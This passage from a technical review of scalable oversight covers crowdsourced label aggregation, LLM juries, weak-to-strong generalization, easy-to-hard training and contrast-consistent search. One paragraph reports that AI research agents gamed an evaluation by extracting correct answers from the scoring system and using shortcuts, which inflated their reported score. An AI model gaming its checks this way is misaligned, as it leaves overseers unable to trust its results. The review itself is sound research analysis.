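As the difficulty $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the accuracy of a worker of skill 0.9 falls from 90% to 50%. Hard questions in this model make votes less informative but never misleading, so the model cannot represent a hard slice. Letting $t$ exceed 1 would allow misleading questions, but the votes could then no longer distinguish them from straightforward questions with the opposite answer. If the right answer is written as $a = +1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, the votes depend on $a$ and $t$ only through the product $a(1-t)$. When $1-t$ can be negative, a misleading question whose answer is yes produces the same votes as a straightforward one whose answer is no. This is the mirror-image problem again, but it now arises for each question separately, and an assumption about the workers' average accuracy no longer solves it.

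Shah and Yu also allow for several types of workers and questions. Workers do well on questions of their own type and guess on the rest. Shah and Yu have all the workers answer a shared sample of questions, then group the workers into types by how often their answers agree. This method handles specialists with fewer answers than a majority vote needs, but it too assumes that no worker is right less than half the time.

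Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, look for the experts directly. They search for an "expert core", a set of workers who agree with one another more than chance would explain. In a small example, three experts and three guessers answer eight questions with five options each. The experts agree with one another on five to seven questions. Pairs that include a guesser agree on one to three, except for one lucky pair that agrees on five. On the last question, a wrong answer gets three votes and the right answer two, but among the experts the right answer wins two to one. On six real sets of specialist questions, covering subjects from medicine to Pokémon, Kawase and colleagues found that existing methods did much better when they used only the core's answers.

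Their model assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, so non-experts rarely agree. A shared misconception breaks that assumption. If most reviewers pass code just because it looks tidy, they will agree with one another very often, and a search for the workers who agree most with each other will probably select them.

### More popular than predicted

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. The method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, called the surprisingly popular answer. It needs no track record, so it works even on a single question.

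The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and historic city. People who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and can guess that many others will wrongly say yes. So yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and no voters also expect a large yes vote. The actual yes vote is smaller than predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular. Most people also say yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, but this time the yes vote is larger than predicted, and yes is right.

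Weighting votes by how confident people say they are isn't a reliable way to find the right answer. In the experiment it didn't help with Philadelphia, because the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also show, with idealized versions of the two questions, that it isn't reliable even if everyone reasons perfectly. In these models, each person gets a private hint and votes for the answer that then seems more likely. Everyone knows how likely each answer was before the hints and how people would vote if it were true, but nobody knows which answer is true.

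| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes before any hints | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes votes if the answer is yes | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes votes if the answer is no | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Right answer | no | yes |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
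| Average predicted yes share | 81% | 42% |

For example, a yes voter on Philadelphia weighs $\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}=\frac59$ for yes against $\frac{5}{12}\times\frac23=\frac{5}{18}$ for no, and so is two-thirds confident. The same voter predicts a yes share of $\frac23\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac13\times\frac23=\frac67$, or 86%. The votes and confidences are the same for both questions, but the right answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. The voters' predictions distinguish the questions, because yes gets 67% of the vote on both, but its average predicted share is 81% for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia.

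Prelec and colleagues prove a general version of the negative result. For any set of votes and confidences, and any answer, there is some set of prior beliefs under which that answer is right and people would have reported exactly those votes and confidences.

They also prove that in a model of this kind with two possible answers, people on average underestimate the vote for the right answer, unless everyone votes for it. Votes for an answer are evidence for it, so they are more common when it is true than when it is false. Each person predicts an average of the vote shares in those two cases, weighted by how likely they think each case is. For the right answer, the actual share is the higher of the two, so nobody predicts more than that, and anyone who isn't certain of the truth predicts less.

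With three or more options, several answers can beat their predictions at once, so the rule needs a correction. Let $v_k$ be the share of votes for answer $k$, and let $q_{ki}$ be the share that people who voted for $k$ predict for answer $i$. The right answer is the one with the highest

$$V(k) = v_k \sum_i \frac{q_{ki}}{q_{ik}}$$

provided that the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than other people do. On the Philadelphia model, "no" scores 2.0 and "yes" 0.8.

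### Results on 490 questions

The experiments covered 490 yes/no judgments. Students judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, online workers answered general-knowledge questions, dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of paintings. Across all items, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21% less often than the majority's answer. On the items where participants also reported their confidence, it was wrong 24% less often than the answer chosen by confidence-weighted voting.

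The art professionals often undervalued expensive paintings. They reasonably assumed that paintings worth over $30,000 are rare, but a vote counts that shared assumption once for every voter. An average professional put a painting worth $100,000 above $30,000 about 30% of the time, and the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed to call a painting expensive from 50% to about 25%.

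The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The general-knowledge result matters more for hard tasks, because Prelec and colleagues chose those 80 questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. If the majority made 40 errors, a 14% cut would leave about 34. The gain was probably small because people didn't know what others would say. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general-knowledge questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority answer.

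### Who has to know what

The guarantee is for the best answer given the evidence the crowd has, so someone in the crowd must have the decisive evidence, as the people who know about Harrisburg do. If every reviewer passes a buggy program and expects everyone else to pass it, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so there is no surprise to use. Under the fixed reading of "30% correct", in which reviewers always get the same questions wrong, 70 of the 100 subtle questions are like this.

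Even with an informed minority, the method can fail if the majority misjudges what other people will see. Suppose a program has a bug that looks harmless. The 30% of reviewers who spot it predict that 80% will pass the program, and the 70% who miss it predict 95%. The average prediction is about 90%, but only 70% pass it, so the method correctly picks "bug". Now suppose the code is fine but has an odd-looking line, and 70% of reviewers report a bug. They may well think most people would overlook it, and predict that only 40% will report it. If the other 30% of reviewers predict 60%, the average is 46%, so "bug" is surprisingly popular and the method wrongly picks it. This can't happen in the idealized model, where everybody knows how people would vote under each answer, but real reviewers don't know that.

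Smaller departures from ideal reasoning matter less. Prelec and colleagues show that the method still works if people predict the vote only for the answer they believe, without considering the alternative. Dishonest predictions are a bigger worry, since someone who wants an answer to win can predict a low vote for it. To discourage this, the researchers suggest a payment scheme that rewards honest reports.

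### Crowds of language models

Judgments from language models are much cheaper than judgments from people, so researchers have tried the same methods on crowds of models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put yes/no questions to five open models, 25 times each, and asked for answers, confidence and predictions of the vote. They compared five rules for combining the responses, including majority voting and surprisingly popular voting, on four sets of questions, and found that none was consistently better than a single answer from one model.

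On a small set of expert-level questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, where accuracy was 5.7%, picking the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other three sets, the opposite answer did about as well as chance. The surprisingly popular method needs a minority who know the truth and expect the majority to miss it, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that crowds of models rarely contain such a minority. Much of each crowd was also one model asked repeatedly. If a model gets an answer right on one try in 25, that try probably didn't draw on any evidence that the other 24 lacked.

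*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), by Ai, Pan and colleagues, shows theoretically that if models err independently and none is worse than chance, the right answer's expected lead is smaller under surprisingly popular voting than under majority voting. In a simulation with two options and four models, whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%, surprisingly popular voting scored 80% and majority voting scored 85%. However, Ai and colleagues infer the models' predictions from how often the models agree over the whole set of questions, instead of asking for them. A model's "prediction" therefore can't reflect an awareness that a particular question is misleading, which is the information that made the method work for Philadelphia.

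They also tried Dawid-Skene-style weights, estimated without any right answers, on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The weights raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4%. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17% to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Accuracy on these questions is low partly because the researchers used the answer key to select them.

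Shared errors are common. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a competition mathematics question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models also agreed more than chance would explain when they were shown random strings of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, so shared facts can't be the whole reason. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) reports that models often converge on the same incorrect program. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), a study of 22 models, found that wrong answers leaned toward the option with the most Wikipedia page views, much like the Philadelphia mistake.

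Combining models can still help when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one strong model write twelve solutions to each problem, and found that agreement among several other models was the best way to choose between them. On AIME-24, a set of competition mathematics problems, this method did as well as a perfect selector. The paper attributes this to the models' differing errors, but also estimates a floor of shared errors that consensus cannot remove. AIME may be unusually favorable because its answers are whole numbers up to 999, which leaves room for many different wrong answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when the plurality answer was wrong, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of the wrong responses on AIME, depending on the model, and 65% to 87% on MATH, another set of competition problems.

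The evidence looks less favorable when models judge other systems' work, as an overseer does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. The judges graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. On the 84 judgments where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' 252 verdicts repeated its wrong answer, even though Jev works so differently. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. The same comparison with a second classifier, from Perplexity, gave 86.5% against an expected 48%.

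"Wrong" means different from the human label, and the human raters had disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these may not be errors. But the excess agreement also appears across all of Jev's errors, not just the confident ones. Human raters gave essays by language learners one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models did so more than about 4% of the time. A jury of such judges will mark good essays down however many members it has, and pooling verdicts did not significantly beat the best single judge in any of the study's conditions.

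## The view that wrong labels can still draw out what the model knows

Combining judges' verdicts can't supply knowledge that none of them has, but the model being trained may already have it. If so, the labels may only need to show which question the model should answer, and they can do that even if many of them are wrong.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known case for this view in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor therefore only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows", rather than teach it anything new. If they are right, the lower bound from noisy-label theory doesn't apply.

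To test the idea, they replaced the human overseer with a small AI model, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, meaning that it gets some extra training on one task. This model is the weak supervisor, and it then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

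Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%, the PGR is 12/24, or 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's score, and a PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor.

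### The results of 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, all converted to yes/no questions, students almost always beat their supervisors. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students.

On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students trained on very weak supervisors' labels did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, so in those cases the labels seem to have suppressed the model's knowledge instead of drawing it out.

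The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, which is the job of a reward model in RLHF. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. This task is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Because the "correct" labels were people's own preferences, even a PGR of 1 would only have meant that the student had learned to reproduce human judgments, including any mistakes that people usually make.

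The best evidence that weak labels draw out knowledge comes from a test with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained with correct labels scored 72% on the original large model and 78% on the same model after it had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answers easier to find inside the model, although training the probes still required correct labels.

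The amount of training mattered too. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data a student would copy its supervisor perfectly and the PGR would be zero. Noisy-label theory predicts the same result when the supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a limited supply of weak labels can by itself let a student beat its teacher, even if the two have the same capacity. A developer who responds to poor labels by collecting many more of them may therefore lose some of the benefit.

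### Rewarding the student's confidence

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. Let $f$ be the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The new objective is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

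where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the student's probabilities fit a target. This is the same as training the student toward a single target, $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f$. Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 10% chance of having a bug and the student thinks that it has one. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 10%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.025 + 0.75, or 77.5%, so the student keeps its opinion.

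The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the labels what the task is. The rounding also relies on some outside knowledge. The researchers had balanced the tasks so that half the answers were yes, so the rounding counts the half of each batch that the student rates highest as "yes".

The confidence term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mainly by making students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It slightly hurt smaller students, and none of the methods in the study worked in every setting.

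The term rewards confidence whether or not the student is right. A student that has learned the rule "tidy code has no bugs" by the end of the warm-up will become more confident in it. Whether the student learns such a rule by then probably depends on how easy the mistake is to imitate, which Burns and colleagues also tested with artificial errors.

### When copying a mistake costs accuracy elsewhere

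Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct its supervisor without a confidence term. They assume that the supervisor always gives the same case the same label, as on the fixed reading of "30% correct", and may leave some cases unlabeled. They aim to explain both pseudolabel correction, where the student is more accurate than the supervisor on the cases the supervisor labeled, and coverage expansion, where the student also does well on the cases the supervisor skipped.

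Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that sees only which words appear can match every label by learning the rule itself, and then it does no better than the rule. A student that represents reviews by their meaning can't easily do that. If a sarcastic review calls a film "an incredible waste of time", the rule labels it positive, but it correctly labels some similar reviews, such as paraphrases, as negative. A student that treats similar reviews alike can copy the mistake only by getting those reviews wrong too, so it would match fewer labels overall.

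The expansion condition makes this precise. Take all the cases with one true answer, and divide them into those that the supervisor labels correctly and those that it mislabels. The condition holds with strength $c$ if any large enough set of correctly labeled cases, making up a share $s$ of them, has neighbors among at least a share $cs$ of the mislabeled ones. (Lang and colleagues require this only for sets that the student could produce.) If the supervisor's error rate is $\alpha$ (no longer the weight in the confidence term) and the student always gives neighbors the same answer, then

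$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right)$$

provided that the student fits the labels reasonably well. With $\alpha = 20\%$, $c = 0.8$ and a student that disagrees with 20% of the labels, the bound is 16%, so the student must be better than its supervisor. With no expansion the bound is 40%, which is no use. A fuller version allows for students that sometimes treat neighbors differently, and a similar theorem covers the unlabeled cases.

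Lang and colleagues tried the crude rule on real film reviews. The rule was wrong on 11% of negative reviews and the student on 4%, but on positive reviews the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. (The student's figures are from the worst of five runs.) The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The theorem correctly predicted a correction for negative reviews and did not guarantee one for positive reviews. On reviews that the rule had skipped, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

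The theorem requires the supervisor's error rate to be below one half among all cases with the same true answer. A class of cases can meet this requirement even if it contains a hard slice that does not. In the code-review example, suppose that half the programs of each kind have a bug. The overseer then mislabels 11.5% of the buggy programs, with subtle bugs accounting for 7 of the 11.5 points. If the mislabeled subtle programs have no correctly labeled neighbors, $c$ can be at most 4.5/11.5, or 0.39. A student that corrects every routine mistake and copies every subtle one disagrees with 4.5% of the labels, and the bound is about 9.3%. The theorem can therefore guarantee that the student beats its supervisor even though the student corrects nothing on the hard slice.

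The theorem doesn't cover the subtle programs on their own, because the supervisor is wrong on 70% of them. But the same reasoning shows how a student can learn the wrong answer. If the supervisor is mostly wrong across a neighborhood of similar programs, a student that treats them alike will match the most labels by giving the wrong answer on all of them, even those the supervisor labeled correctly. If we swap the two answers, the supervisor's error rate becomes 30%, and the theorem then guarantees, if expansion is strong, that the student will be close to the wrong answer.

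### Which mistakes a student inherits

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses simple mathematical models to show three other ways a student can outperform its supervisor.

The first concerns regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions that keeps a model from fitting noise. If the supervisor used too small a penalty, its labels contain some of the noise from its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth it out. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best level, this method can't help.

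A student can still outperform a perfectly tuned supervisor if pretraining has prepared it for the task. In the second model, the student's penalty is weakest in a direction that pretraining has identified as promising, so the student finds the right solution more easily.

The third model is the closest to Burns and colleagues' idea. The task has an easy part and a hard part, and a supervisor with no pretraining learns only the easy part. Moniri and Hassani compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes grammar and vocabulary (easy, but specific to the language) and reasoning (hard, but useful in any language). A student that can already reason learns the grammar from the supervisor and keeps its reasoning. Moniri and Hassani prove this for a single training step, and warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard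 part. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also proves that a student can learn the supervisor's task while keeping what it learned in pretraining.

The supervisor in the third model has no knowledge of the hard part, so its labels contain almost no information about it. On a hard slice, however, the labels favor wrong answers, so the student has to avoid fitting them as well as draw on its prior knowledge.

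Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study which mistakes get through. For a simple kind of linear student, the student's average squared error is

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent}$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if the supervisors' largest error is of a kind that the student can't represent, and 6 if it can. A more flexible student has a smaller $A$ but can represent more of the supervisor's mistakes. This is bad news for mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as passing tidy code, since a large language model can represent such a rule easily.

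### AI researchers reach a PGR of 0.97

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported far better results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on a task much like the one on which OpenAI had got its worst results. The student had to choose the better of two chatbot responses. Both models were small. The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. Two of the researchers, working at Anthropic, spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in parallel, shared their findings and reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000.

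Several of the agents' methods use the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust:

- One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones, without using any labels. Such a direction doesn't show which side is the better one, so the method picks the side that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains mainly on examples where the label and the direction agree. Finally, it adjusts the student to be confident and to give the same verdict when the two responses swap places.
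- Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example and combines the label with the student's initial opinion by Bayes' rule. It resembles the Dawid-Skene method from crowdsourcing, except that the supervisor's accuracy can vary from question to question.
- A third, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label.

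These methods would probably behave quite differently on a hard slice where most labels are wrong. The first needs the weak labels to be right only over the dataset as a whole, so it could still get the slice right if the direction it finds tracks quality there. The second could do so if the student's initial prediction is right and the method detects that the supervisor is unreliable. The third would tend to keep wrong labels that similar cases share, and systematic errors produce such labels.

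The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a set of math problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and used that instead of the supervisor's labels. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. They tried many random starting points and kept the one with the best score. Some extracted correct test answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR went up. The researchers had kept the math and coding sets out of the main search, partly because of such shortcuts. But the agents could submit to the scoring system as often as they liked, so the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

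Every submission also gave the agents some information about the correct labels, even when they didn't cheat. Running the same search on a real hard slice would require trusted labels to compute the PGR.

The best method also worked on the math and coding problems without changes to its design. Another worked on math but failed on code, where the student's initial opinions were much less accurate. When the researchers tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences, it gained only half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they had only asked it to pick A or B without reasoning first. They may be right, but the result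 also shows that a large, capable model doesn't automatically have a usable opinion.

### A high average can hide a wrong slice

A high PGR doesn't show that the student is right on the hard slice, because PGR is an average. If $w$ is the share of the total gap between supervisor and ceiling that lies on the slice, then

$$\text{PGR} = w\,\text{PGR}_{\text{slice}} + (1-w)\,\text{PGR}_{\text{rest}}$$

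Suppose a weak supervisor gets 75% of the 900 routine code-review questions right and 30% of the 100 subtle ones, for a total of 705. The ceiling model gets all 1,000 right. A student that learns the supervisor's most common answer to each kind of question gets all the routine questions right and all the subtle ones wrong, for a total of 900. Its PGR is 195/295, or 0.66, which most researchers would call a success. On the subtle questions alone its PGR is −0.43.

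The same score is more reassuring if the overseer is good at ordinary cases. The original overseer got 885 questions right, and 70 of its 115 mistakes were on subtle questions. A student that corrected all 45 other mistakes would have a PGR of only 0.39, so any higher score requires some progress on the subtle questions. In either case, a PGR of 0.97 leaves little room for a slice that the student gets wrong, unless the slice is a very small part of the gap or the student beats the ceiling model elsewhere.

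The most direct evidence comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), in which Goel, Strüber and colleagues split their results by whether the supervisor was right. They used the confidence term to train students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study. On average the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, a PGR of about 0.46. The students were right 71.9% of the time on questions where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right. They were also right 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, so they learned some things from their supervisors that training on correct labels hadn't brought out.

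The 71.9% figure rules out simple copying by the students, but it doesn't settle what happens on a hard slice. Goel and colleagues sorted the questions one at a time, so this group includes isolated mistakes on kinds of question that the supervisor usually gets right, which are easy to correct according to the theory. If up to 28% of the group came from hard slices, the students could have been wrong on all of those questions. The group also leaves out questions that the ceiling model got wrong, on which the students probably did worse. And the students scored 75.1% before they saw any weak labels, so many of their right answers may be ones they already gave and kept through training.

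In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) compared students with their supervisors on recognizable groups of cases. In one of their image collections, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land, and only 5% of the pictures break this pattern. A supervisor that learned from these pictures tends to rely on the background. When the student's training pictures had the same imbalance, students beat their supervisors both on average and on the group with the lowest accuracy. The gain shrank when the supervisor labeled more of the unusual pictures for the student's training. In their mathematical model, this kind of mismatch can make the student worse than its supervisor even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results, with a 21% relative gain in accuracy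 on the worst group of birds. However, the supervisor may still have been right on most of the worst group, since that is only the group with the lowest accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also found that students gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. The small supervisors in these experiments often erred where a large student already leaned toward the right answer. A human overseer may be a harder case, because a model trained on human writing may share the mistakes that people make most consistently. Burns and colleagues add that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small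 model's.

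## The view that hard cases are better left unlabelled

A developer who knows which cases are hard could leave the overseer's labels for them out of training, so that the model can't copy the mistakes in those labels. In the code-review example, the full set of labels favored a system that gets every subtle question wrong over one that is always right. Without the 100 labels on subtle questions, the two systems match equally many of the rest. The remaining labels favor neither system, so what the model does with subtle bugs depends on what it already knows.

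Researchers have tried this in two ways. In easy-to-hard generalization, they train a model on easy cases with good labels and hope it answers hard ones correctly. In unsupervised elicitation, they use no outside labels and try to draw out the model's own judgment of what is true. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists the model itself as one of three sources of reward beyond human evaluation, along with stored reference answers and observable results.

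### Good labels on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how much a developer loses by labeling only easy questions. They measured hardness in seven ways. Six reflect human difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the thinking skill required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how hard weaker models find it to learn the answer. They then compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after no training, after training on easy questions and after training on hard ones:

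$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

This resembles the PGR, except that the baseline is the same model without training instead of a weak supervisor.

The main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and it was often just shown ten solved examples in its prompt rather than trained on them. On science exams, trivia and math word problems, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap for every human measure of hardness. Very easy examples recovered less. On college-level science and math questions, third-grade science examples recovered 57% of the gap, compared with 74% for eighth-grade examples.

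A model can have high recovery and still be inaccurate. If it scores 50% on hard questions untrained, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones, the recovery is 80%, but the model trained on easy examples still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong. Easy labels may be nearly as good as hard ones partly because the model learns little from either. Hase and colleagues think that training mostly draws out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones.

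They also tested training when hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data worked better once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Where overseers mislabel more than half of the hard questions, the case for leaving those labels out should be even stronger. However, the experiments couldn't include questions that nobody can label well, because scoring the models required reliable answers. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

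In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) suggest training an evaluator on the easy labels, because judging a solution is often easier than producing one. They used competition math problems in five levels of difficulty, with solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained a reward model to check each step of the easy solutions, then used it to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning on problems of every level. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0%. The previous best, 33.0%, came from a model trained on all five levels.

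Most of that gain came on the easy problems. The model solved 23 more of those, but only about three more of the 262 hard problems (levels 4 and 5), where accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. With a different training set, accuracy on the hard problems rose more, from 12.2% to 14.9%. The evaluator seems more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and an evaluator on introductory programming problems only. The model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt and 10.7% when the evaluator chose the best of 16 attempts.

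### Hard for people or hard for models

Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

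$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Researchers split each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. When the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than with no training. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning, where models trained on easier problems failed to generalize to harder ones.

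Kordi and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means, because most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with the models' difficulty scores. Some cases that are hard for the overseer may be easy for a capable model, and easy examples then only have to show the model what the task is. If nearly all models fail on a question, they may lack the knowledge to answer it, and labels on easier questions can't supply that knowledge.

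That can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with their model-based measure. The two studies also make different comparisons. Kordi and colleagues left out the results for training and testing on the same group, so they don't show how much labels of the right difficulty would have helped. On one of the six datasets, grade-school science, training on any group barely changed accuracy on the others.

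### Looking for truth inside the model

Unsupervised elicitation began with a method for reading answers from a model's internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into two statements, one that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". It records the model's activations for both, and subtracts the average "yes" activation from the first and the average "no" activation from the second, so that the two words themselves don't matter. Then it trains a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no", by minimizing

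$$L = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term penalizes indecision. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two values of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Another test, more relevant to hard cases, put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This misled one model, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that case at least, CCS could still find the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

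CCS can reach a small loss without finding the truth. Any set of answers to the questions, however absurd, gives zero loss if the probe assigns probability 1 to each chosen answer and 0 to its opposite. With $n$ questions there are $2^n$ such solutions, including one that matches the overseer's answer to every question. Because the probe is linear, it can reach only the solutions that the model represents in a simple way, and it tends to find the most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent need not be between true and false.

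The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", a mirror-image problem that crowdsourcing methods share. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two options gave the better result. Choosing it that way requires correct labels, though they describe a method that could in principle settle the question without them.

### Internal coherence maximization

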